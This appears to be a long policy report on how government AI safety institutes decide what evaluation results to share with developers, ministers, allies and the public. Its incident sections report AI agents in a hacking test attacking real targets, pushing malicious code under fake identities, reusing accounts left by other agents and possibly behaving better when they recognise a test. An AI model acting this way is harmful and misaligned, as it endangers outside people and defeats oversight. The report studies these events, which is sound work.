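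| Gray Area | Decides case by case | Preliminary research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests carried out after release; pre-deployment results shared after release |
| High Trust | Does not share with the network by default, but may share with specific allies | Pre-deployment results shared before release; access to unreleased models; model weights, private datasets and other trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies |

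Thurnherr also rates each kind of information for its effect on company trust, security and national leadership in AI, and each of the three benefits. The ratings are preliminary judgements, not based on measurements of how often institutes leak or how developers respond.

Everything in the No Brainers tier concerns how to test models or run an institute, not what a particular model can do. An institute could therefore share the whole tier and still leave the network unaware of a dangerous model that is about to launch. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives a similar ranking for rival states, rating shared protocols as an easier area for cooperation than evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what all the parties already know, so sharing them reveals little.

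High Trust information can be very valuable to other countries. Thurnherr notes that a report of a cyber incident at an AI company could help other institutes prepare for the misuse of a stolen model. But a detailed report would also describe the company's weaknesses, and Thurnherr doubts that the network in its current form is the right place to share it. A less detailed version might be suitable.

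Detailed evaluation methods, which include techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities, have the most doubtful placement. They are in the Gray Area, although the danger of misuse after a leak seems to make the answer to the second question a clear yes. Even a simple technique can be powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and later became part of some models' standing instructions. The placement makes sense only if the category mixes harmless methods with dangerous ones. If it does, an institute should separate them before applying the questions.

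In its early account of its approach, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results.

### Why the release date matters

Thurnherr puts the same pre-deployment results in the High Trust tier before release and in the Gray Area afterwards. Before release, competitors can learn from a score what a product does well and roughly when to expect it, and could change their own launch plans. A rival government could use the same information to judge how far behind its own companies are.

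After release, anyone with access to the model can run their own tests, so sharing the institute's score reveals much less. The developer may also have published its own results. Amazon, for example, promises to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a leading model, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Other governments have a stronger claim to the results by then, because people in their countries may be using the model.

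Even after launch, the results do not become a "No Brainer" to share. Thurnherr thinks sharing detailed results without the developer's agreement could still damage the institute's relationship with the developer. Some findings also remain secret, because ordinary customers cannot repeat tests that an institute ran on a version without safeguards.

"After release" can also be hard to define. During OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model was in use but most people could not test it. A company may never release a model that it uses only for its own research, so an institute that waited for a public launch might never share anything about it. A better test might be whether the partner could now learn the same thing for itself.

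A weakness in the model's safeguards becomes riskier to disclose after launch, because anyone who learns of it can try it. Before launch, few people can reach the model, so few could exploit the weakness. The risk of sharing therefore depends mainly on whether the developer has fixed the problem, which may happen before or after launch.

### How much detail to share

Thurnherr writes that the level of detail matters for evaluation results, and an institute can often move a result into a less sensitive tier by leaving out some of the detail. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, did this with a test of how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives an overall grade for each system but reports results for each type of attack and each type of hazard only as totals across all the systems.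 Readers can therefore see which attacks work best in general but not which one to use against a particular product.

MLCommons also had a statistical reason. One of its member organisations suggested that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, which the consortium could not yet supply for each system and hazard. Institutes are likely to face the same problem after a few days of testing, because splitting the results into narrow categories leaves few tests in each and may make the most revealing figures the least reliable.

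An institute testing a single new model cannot conceal its results by combining them with those of other models, but it could describe roughly how close the model is to a dangerous ability. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes a scale for developers based on "precursory capabilities", simpler skills without which the dangerous act would be impossible. An institute could use the same scale to tell a partner that a model has acquired most of the skills needed for a biological attack, without describing the test questions or the model's answers.

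*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on modelling AI risks favoured a similar division, sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. If so, an institute could leave out the numbers and the recipient would lose little.

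But leaving out too much can mislead people. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, compare four levels of public disclosure about outside reviews of AI companies: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They warn that readers may take a bare statement as a sign that all is well. A summary should therefore describe the evaluators' access and the limits of their work. An institute could include the same details when it sends a summary to a partner.

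### A test report split into parts

Suppose the institute from the earlier example has written a report on its finding that an unreleased model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory step. The report contains a headline score, transcripts, the method testers used to elicit the ability, a weakness in the safeguards, and details of the model's design. If officials treat the report as one item, they may withhold all of it from the network because of a single sensitive paragraph. They can avoid this by asking Thurnherr's two questions about each part.

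| Part of the report | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Withhold from the network | Decide case by case |
| Transcripts | Withhold | Withhold dangerous passages; decide case by case on the rest |
| Elicitation method | Withhold if it brings out dangerous abilities | Withhold if it brings out dangerous abilities |
| Safeguard weakness | Withhold | Withhold until the developer has fixed it, then decide case by case |
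| Model details | Withhold | Withhold |

The launch changes the sensitivity of the headline score most, for the reasons above. The transcripts are harder to decide on because they are both commercially sensitive and potentially dangerous. The launch removes some of the commercial secrecy, but correct instructions for the laboratory step are just as dangerous afterward. The institute could cut those passages and share the rest, though a partner would then have trouble checking whether the model's advice was correct.

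The elicitation method is just as sensitive after the launch as before it. It may belong to the institute and reveal nothing about the company, but it could work on other models that are already public. The institute might reasonably share it with one ally that has biosecurity experts and a secure network, and keep it from everyone else.

Pre-deployment tests regularly find weaknesses in safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Even after a company fixes a weakness, an institute should check whether the same technique works on other companies' models before sharing it widely. If it does, the institute should tell those companies first.

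Model details, such as the design of a safety filter, stay secret for as long as they are commercially valuable. But withholding them can make a model's test score harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see a model's standing instructions can tell whether it failed a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because the instructions stopped it from answering. A partner who receives only a low score might wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. The institute can prevent this by adding a sentence saying that the model refused, without reproducing the instructions.

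After this exercise, the institute has almost nothing it can share with the network before release. It could still offer a forecast that doesn't name the model, such as that it expects systems with this ability to reach the public within months. Thurnherr puts capability forecasts in the Gray Area. But with only one large launch due that month, partners could easily guess which model the institute meant.

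### A worked calculation

The two questions show only whether an item is risky. A simple calculation can compare the risk with the benefit. The example below uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units of gain and loss, and is not part of Thurnherr's framework.

Suppose an institute is thinking of sending a result to ten partners before release, and each partner has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 9.6%. A leak would cost 50 units in expected lost access to future models and 40 units in other harm, such as help to attackers. The expected loss from sharing is the chance of a leak multiplied by its cost:

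0.096 × (50 + 40) ≈ 8.6 units

If sharing the results has a benefit of 5 units, the institute should not share them. The table shows how the answer changes if the developer consents, if the institute shares with only one partner, or if it waits until after release.

| Case | Chance of a leak | Cost of a leak | Expected loss | Benefit | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten partners, before release | 9.6% | 90 | 8.6 | 5 | No |
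| Ten partners, before release, developer consents | 9.6% | 40 | 3.8 | 5 | Yes |
| One partner, before release | 1% | 90 | 0.9 | 3 | Yes |
| Ten partners, after release | 9.6% | 30 | 2.9 | 4 | Yes |

Consent removes the 50 units of lost access if we assume that developers won't punish an institute for sharing they approved. A developer might agree to the sharing and still be furious about a leak. But with ten partners and a benefit of 5, sharing is worthwhile as long as consent removes at least 38 of the 50 units.

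A developer's consent waives only its own commercial interest in secrecy. The other 40 units of harm fall on the public and on national security, and the developer cannot accept the risk of a biological attack on everyone else's behalf. If the item were a working method for eliciting weapons advice, that harm might be several hundred units, and the institute should refuse to share it even if the developer agreed.

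The first recipient brings most of the benefit. One ally with the right experts can check the finding, which is worth 3 units here. Adding nine more partners brings only 2 more units of benefit but raises the expected loss by 7.7. It therefore makes sense to start with the partner who can do the most with the result. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank report, proposes tiered membership for the network, which could provide a smaller audience. But the core tier would consist of countries with established institutes or similar bodies, so it would include most of the present members.

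Waiting until after release to share a result reduces the harm of a leak from 90 units to 30, made up of 20 units of lost access and 10 of other harm. The benefit of sharing falls only from 5 to 4, because partners have less time to prepare. Waiting would look much worse if the result described an immediate danger.

### What the calculation leaves out

Leaks by different partners are probably not independent. If all ten store the result on one shared system, and that system has its own 5% chance of a breach, the total chance of a leak rises from 9.6% to about 14%. But correlation can also lower the total. If the partners' 1% risks all came from the same cause, so that either all of them leaked or none did, the chance of a leak would be 1% and sharing with all ten would be worthwhile. An institute therefore needs to know why a partner might leak as well as how often.

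The calculation also counts lost access only when a leak occurs. A developer may be just as angry to discover that an institute shared its results without permission, even if every recipient kept them safe. This matters most with a single partner, where sharing has an advantage of 2.1 units. A chance of just over 4% that the developer finds out and reacts as it would to a leak would cancel that advantage.

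A more important omission is the harm that a warning could prevent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that telling the ten partners would prevent a disaster worth 400 units. That adds 4 units to the benefit of sharing before release, bringing it to 9, which exceeds the expected loss of 8.6. For the most serious findings, the decision may depend almost entirely on how much harm a warning is expected to prevent.

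Governments faced a choice of this kind in December 2026, after the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some cryptography in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), and the companies will not publish their methods.

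The finding came from the companies rather than from an institute's tests, but governments' handling of it fits Thurnherr's scheme well. The answer to the second question was plainly yes, and the Americans told a close ally in private. The public learned that a problem existed without learning how to exploit it. Even that limited disclosure had a downside. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. An institute that shares a conclusion without details should expect people to guess at the rest.

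Nobody has measured the numbers this calculation needs, including how often institutes leak, and a small change in the leak rate can change whether sharing is worthwhile. With ten partners and no consent, sharing becomes worthwhile if each partner's chance of leaking is below about 0.57%, rather than the assumed 1%. With consent, it stops being worthwhile above about 1.3%. An official could not confidently tell these rates apart. It is also unclear how to measure lost access to a model and a higher risk of a biological attack on the same scale.

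Some organisations do not use average harm for decisions like this. MLCommons treated each disclosure as irreversible and judged its material by the worst realistic harm. That is sensible for publication, because attackers can read whatever a consortium puts online. The same standard would be too strict for confidential sharing. Before release, the worst-case harm is 90 units even if the institute shares with only one careful ally, so the institute would never share anything. Still, an institute can't take back a document it has sent, so it has good reason to wait when delay would do little harm.

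### The limits Thurnherr acknowledges

Thurnherr expects the framework to need frequent changes because it depends on conditions that may not last. The UK and US institutes could lose their information advantage. There were signs of this for Britain in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. An institute with less to share has less to offer its partners and might come to rely on others' results. Countries may also join or leave the network, which changes who would receive an item and how likely a leak is. Governments may also gain the power to compel access.

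The categories are also too broad. Thurnherr recommends dividing them further, since results on one topic may be far more sensitive than results on another, and a forecast may be harmless or commercially damaging depending on how detailed it is. Finer categories would turn many of the "unclear" ratings into a yes or no. Thurnherr also wants a better account of dual-use information, which can make models both safer and more capable, because the second question is hard to answer without one.

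The framework does not yet count interoperability as a benefit in its own right. Interoperability here means that institutes in different countries can use and compare each other's work. Thurnherr suggests adding it to the capacity benefit or as a separate one. Including it could strengthen the case for sharing detailed evaluation methods in particular, because institutes cannot meaningfully compare scores from different tests.

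## Reporting findings to the developer, to ministers and to the public

When the UK and US institutes decide to share a result, they usually tell the developer first, so that it can fix the problem, and then their own governments. The public may later get an account without the dangerous details. The published agreements do not require this order, and an institute may have to abandon it when people other than the developer need to act quickly.

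### Telling the developer first

A developer needs enough detail to reproduce the problem. If testers find a way past a model's refusals, the company's engineers will want the exact prompts, the model version and settings, and how often the method worked. Once they have changed the safeguard, the institute can test it again. It should try variations as well as the original prompts, because a company can block one prompt and leave the underlying weakness in place. Software security researchers have long worked similarly, reporting a flaw privately and holding back publication until the maker has had time to fix it.

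The UK and US institutes tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for ways an attacker could get around their protections, and the companies published accounts of the work in autumn 2025. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institutes helped the companies find and repair vulnerabilities. The testers had details of the safeguards and non-public tools. AISI described no individual weakness in its announcement and referred readers to the companies' posts.

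This arrangement lets the company show that it fixed a problem, and lets the institute avoid publishing anything an attacker could use. But it is an unreliable way for the public to get bad news. A reader can learn from the company's account that outside testing led to fixes, but can't tell whether the company left out a problem it failed to fix.

Telling the developer first also gives it some control over timing. An institute without legal powers cannot make a company fix a weakness, and it can hardly publish a method of exploiting it that still works, so a slow developer could keep a finding from the public for a long time. To limit such delays, software security researchers often set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not the repair is ready. The published terms of the UK and US agreements include no such deadline. A strict deadline could be dangerous for a model that helps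 people make weapons, since publishing the method to pressure the company would harm the public. When the deadline passed, an institute could instead announce that a serious weakness remained, without explaining how to exploit it.

### Briefing ministers

Ministers rarely need the evidence that engineers need. In the earlier example of the dangerous laboratory step, the developer would need the transcripts and the prompts. For ministers, one page would be enough, stating that the model gives novices help that earlier models did not, how confident the testers are, when the company plans to launch and what health agencies could do before then. The laboratory instructions would be useless to most ministers, and including them would increase the risk of a leak.

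An institute should brief ministers before the developer has finished its fixes if someone in government has to act in the meantime. Health agencies might need weeks to prepare, and if a fix made the day before launch failed, they would have no time left. But early findings are often wrong. If ministers respond publicly to a few days of automated testing and the result turns out to be wrong, the developer can fairly complain, and ministers may take the next warning less seriously. The institute should therefore tell ministers whether the evidence comes from light testing or a full study.

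### Canada's guidance on selective disclosure

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED), advises evaluators on what to tell each audience. The advice is part of a series on good practice by members of the international network. It applies to all evaluators, including companies, independent researchers and government institutes.

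ISED wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should explain what the evaluation was for, how it worked, which model and settings they tested, and how far readers can rely on the results. They should also disclose possible conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer. An institute that depends on a developer for access to its next model has a possible conflict of interest, even if neither pays the other.

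ISED also recommends that almost every published score come with a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with similar questions. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. By the same method, the interval for a model with 87 correct answers is about 79% to 92%. These ranges overlap so much that the test is weak evidence that the second model is better. An institute that publishes only the two scores may therefore damage one company's reputation over a difference that could be due to chance.

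The department lists three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding:

- datasets with dangerous contents, such as questions and answers about making weapons;
- lessons from attempts to break a model's safeguards, if they could help an attacker;
- test questions that developers might use, deliberately or not, to train later models.

Evaluators can describe how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with some invented examples. With ordinary test questions, they can publish part of the set and keep the rest private. ISED warns that they may have to withhold a large proportion, because a company can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

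How much an institute should withhold depends on the audience. The public should get enough detail to understand the result but not enough to misuse it. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, can get more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings, including the vulnerabilities.

ISED would let an evaluator send jailbreak methods securely to members of the international network, whereas under Thurnherr's second question the evaluator would withhold anything that could raise national security risks if it leaked. ISED's approach makes sense for a member that is testing the same model and can look for the same weakness. A member without access to the model could do little with the method except store it, so Thurnherr's caution seems better in that case, at least until the developer has fixed the problem.

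ISED's three categories all concern safety or the quality of the test, not commercial secrecy. An institute that followed the guidance alone would have no reason to hide a low safety score just because it embarrassed the developer. But the guidance does not resolve the two difficulties that institutes face most often in pre-deployment testing. It does not override confidentiality agreements, and ISED gives no separate advice for unreleased models.

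### Forms of publication

Institutes can inform the public in several ways without publishing all their findings. In May 2024 the UK institute published results for leading models without naming them. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pools results to show how abilities are changing over time. Some findings appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks at release. Institutes can also publish results for a named model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK institute, does this, and the UK and US institutes have issued joint reports of the same kind. Institutes can also give general warnings, which need not mention any test, such as the letter the UK institute sent to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026.

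| Form | What it protects | What readers cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed models | Each company's reputation | Which product has the problem |
| Pooled trends | Individual scores, including those of unreleased models | How companies differ |
| Passage in a system card | Whatever the developer prefers to leave out | Whether the passage covers all the important findings |
| Named results after release | Test questions and methods of attack | Anything in time to influence the release |
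| General warning | All details of models and companies | What evidence supports the warning |

Leaving out a model's name protects the company only if nobody can work out which model it is. Suppose an institute publishes its test questions and reports that "Model A" scored 61.4%. Anyone can then put the same questions to released models and see which one scores about 61%. An institute that wants to hide the names may therefore have to round its scores or keep its questions secret, even though openness about methods is otherwise good. Anonymity also casts suspicion on companies whose models did well, because they cannot easily prove that the bad result belongs to a competitor.

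Pooling can fail too. Suppose an institute reports that nine models scored an average of 50% on a test, and the next edition gives an average of 52% for the same nine models and one new one. A reader can calculate the new model's score:

10 × 52 − 9 × 50 = 70%

These numbers are invented, but a regular series of averages could easily expose a new model in this way. The institute can prevent this by adding several models at once or by giving only broad ranges. Trends are still useful to governments, which usually have to plan for what many models will soon be able to do, but they are much less useful to a hospital or bank choosing between two products.

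A developer publishes the system card on the day it releases the model, and it controls both the content and the wording. It may cut an institute's several pages about a weakness to one sentence. If the access agreement allows it, the institute can reduce this problem by publishing its own summary on the same day.

System cards also go out of date. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic reported on incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. It considered the behaviour more serious than any similar behaviour in its earlier system cards, and admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intends. Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns outside its system cards, with criteria for what to report and when. Institutes need something similar,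 since they keep testing models after launch and a system card published at launch doesn't cover later findings.

Results that name the model are the most useful to customers and other researchers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI then reported continued improvement on single hacking challenges and significantly better performance than earlier models on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI could compare these results with its own tests going back to 2023. A high score for hacking ability is a warning, but it is also publicity for the model, and a company may welcome publication for that reason. An institute should be careful not to publish impressive results more readily than embarrassing ones.

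The letter to the Prime Minister revealed the least. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the AI Security Institute's two directors, signed it, and the institute posted it on its website on 30 November, the day Burnham read parts of it to MPs. The head of government heard the warning one day before everyone else. The passages Burnham read name no model or company, so an outsider cannot tell whether a recent test had worried the directors, who also see unreleased models, or they were describing a general trend. People who already trust the institute will probably take the warning seriously, but the passages contain nothing that sceptics can check.

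### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 a UK test produced a finding that affected people outside the institute and the developers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model worked as an agent, taking many steps by itself, and had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

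In ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions by agents on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI still considered it the first time that risks from autonomy and deception had appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

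AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped all runs within an hour. The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service. Before publishing its account on 4 August, it also told GitHub, which hosts the software project. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. AISI said it was working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, but its summary gives no date for its first contact with them.

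The usual order would have suited this case poorly. The people whom Mythos 5 had targeted needed to know at once, and they could protect themselves without waiting for Anthropic to retrain the model. Publishing quickly also carried less risk than it would for a jailbreak. An attacker learns little from reading that an agent invented fake identities, since human criminals often do the same. Anthropic had also already released Mythos 5, so the institute did not reveal an unknown product by naming it.

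### Two accounts of the same incident

Anthropic published its own analysis in stages. On 30 July it reported three break-ins from its own tests, which were separate from the UK case. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the UK report and said it was studying both sets of events in depth. On 9 September it published a paper covering only its own incidents, which by then numbered four, and promised a separate study of the UK case.

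Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The figure was new to many readers, but it agrees with what AISI had published in August. AISI had reported 43 Mythos 5 runs, and one of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions was by GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving nine for Mythos 5.

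The choice of figure still matters, because ten of 122 runs is about 8%, while Anthropic's figure, nine of 43, is about 21%. The second figure gives a better idea of how Mythos 5 behaved, and it is also less flattering to Anthropic. With so few runs, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%, and even that is probably too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent. AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents had found and used them.

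The institute published its own follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), on the same day as Anthropic, and noted in it that the company had done its analysis independently. The technical details are in a longer report by the institute's researchers, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They recreated the exercise in a simulation and studied what the model did and how it explained itself. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

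The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models misbehaved much less. They differed over the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested. If Anthropic is right, customers can expect the newer models to behave better in ordinary use too, but the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory if it depended on the models recognising a test.

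Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model's own explanation of what it believes can be unreliable, which gives some support to the institute's caution. Their findings do not settle the question, because a model that behaves well in a simulation may do so for either reason, and an experiment in another simulation has the same problem. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to think nothing is real.

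Someone who read only Anthropic's account would have seen the more comforting explanation and might not have known that government researchers doubted it. The institute also had access to several companies' models, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other providers. A single developer would find it harder to make that comparison, and readers would have reason to suspect it of bias if it did.

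But the institute had made mistakes of its own. It had left the internet connection open and had no system for monitoring the test live. In some runs, its instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. An institute in this position might be tempted to blame the model, while the developer might prefer to blame the test. AISI admitted its mistakes in August, pointed out that some agents had misbehaved even with correct instructions, and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

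### Publishing early and getting it wrong

Anthropic's first report on its own incidents shows the main danger of publishing quickly. On 30 July the company described the break-ins as closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the internet was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss good evidence that their surroundings were real, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed, and said its early analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents promptly.

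The quick search for incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which a model had internet access. It noticed the gap in August only because it was gathering transcripts to give to METR, and it found the fourth incident among those it had missed. It later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

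AISI also published within days of discovering its incident, but it was more careful about the cause. In August it called its evidence on whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world "a mixed picture" and left the question open. The October work could therefore add to the first report without contradicting it. An institute that has to publish quickly can do the same by reporting the events and numbers first and explaining the model's motives later.

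Readers may distrust even a careful report. Out-Law noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the companies' new tools were. An institute can answer this suspicion more convincingly than a developer because it does not sell the models, but only if readers believe that the developer did not control what the institute published.

### What withholding costs

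METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show unusually clearly what the public loses when a company withholds evidence. Government institutes face similar choices about drafts and redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The review was based only on the company's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out.

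Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the company's safeguards or training would have prevented the harm. After seeing the unpublished examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version, which left those examples out, would therefore probably have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

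Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they changed none of their conclusions after the company read the draft. Yet a right to veto can distort what the public sees even if the company seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them harsh, and developers block two of the harsh ones. The public then sees eight reviews, of which 25% are harsh instead of 40%. Readers will think the industry is doing better than it is, even if every published review is honest.

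METR had somewhat different terms for a larger study in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also freely share its most general conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

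METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day under the same rule about disclosing redactions. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated AI research, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. That conclusion is important for the public to know, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence from its larger study had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

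METR reported that Anthropic's stated aim was to keep out secrets that might help other AI companies move faster. This concern is reasonable, because if the evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was studying. Such evidence would also help Anthropic's competitors, so the company had a commercial reason to remove it too. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot tell which reason mattered more. A government institute with the right clearances could read the full version and tell the public whether it agreed with the redactions, without revealing the redacted material.

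Institutes could also ask for access agreements that give them METR's right to disclose that material was redacted. An institute could then write that "the developer removed material that was important to our conclusions", which would warn readers that the published evidence is incomplete without revealing design secrets. A developer might object because journalists would ask what it had removed, but that objection goes beyond protecting its secrets.

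Governments can withhold results too. According to an unconfirmed, second-hand report in June 2026, the US institute had halted its public reports. Any such halt did not cover every kind of result, since the chemistry scores from Scale AI's partnership with the institute appeared in October. During a halt, developers could still receive their findings privately and fix their models, but customers and independent researchers would not see the institute's findings unless a freedom of information request succeeded.

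A complete halt to publication is also harder to interpret than a redacted report. When an institute publishes nothing about a new model, it may have found no problem, run no test, or agreed not to publish. After each launch, the institute could reduce this doubt by publishing a short notice of whether it tested the model, for how many days, and whether anyone stopped it from publishing more.

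## Sharing results with other governments' institutes

Britain and the United States have a close arrangement for sharing test results, which the UK institute has used to pass on results from a test of an unreleased model. Members of the international network also promised to share results, but their joint exercises have focused on testing methods and mostly used models that anyone can download.

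### The UK–US memorandum

The UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises it but does not reproduce the text. The two countries' institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, work together on research, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allow.

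The reference to contracts protects developers, because the memorandum does not override an access agreement that forbids the UK institute from passing on results. The memorandum also does not oblige either institute to send anything, since each has only stated an intention. If a contract with a developer does not mention foreign partners, the published summary does not help, and an official would have to ask the developer or guess whether it would object.

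### The first known transfer

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* states that the UK institute tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with the US institute under a memorandum of understanding. Hersey (2024) reported the transfer on 21 June in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, so the US institute had the results by then, and quite possibly before the launch.

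The US institute got results from its ally before it had signed its own agreement with Anthropic, when it had no formal arrangement to get them from the company. Thurnherr's framework allows this kind of sharing only with specific allies.

Anthropic itself announced the transfer, which suggests that it had agreed to it or at least did not mind. In August Anthropic signed an agreement with the US institute, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the new work would build on the British test, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported. The sharing may not have led to the agreement, but it evidently did not prevent it.

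However, these results were probably easy for Anthropic to share. The company had concluded that the model did not pose a risk of catastrophic harm, and it considered the improvement over its previous best model too small to require its full set of safety evaluations. A developer might react differently if an institute wanted to tell a foreign government that an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon. It is also unclear whether the UK institute sent transcripts, scores or only its conclusions. Hersey reported that the institute planned to publish some of the results.

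### Two joint tests

By the autumn of 2024 the US institute had its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two institutes tested a model from each company together. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* four weeks later. The second was o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* 13 days later. Both times the institutes gave the developer their findings before the model's release.

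Each institute ran its own tests, and they helped each other improve their methods and interpret the findings. The table gives the main published scores. "Best rival" means the highest score among the other models the institute tested for comparison. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
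|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking tests, a model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The "apprentice" challenges required the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience. On the American set, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved.

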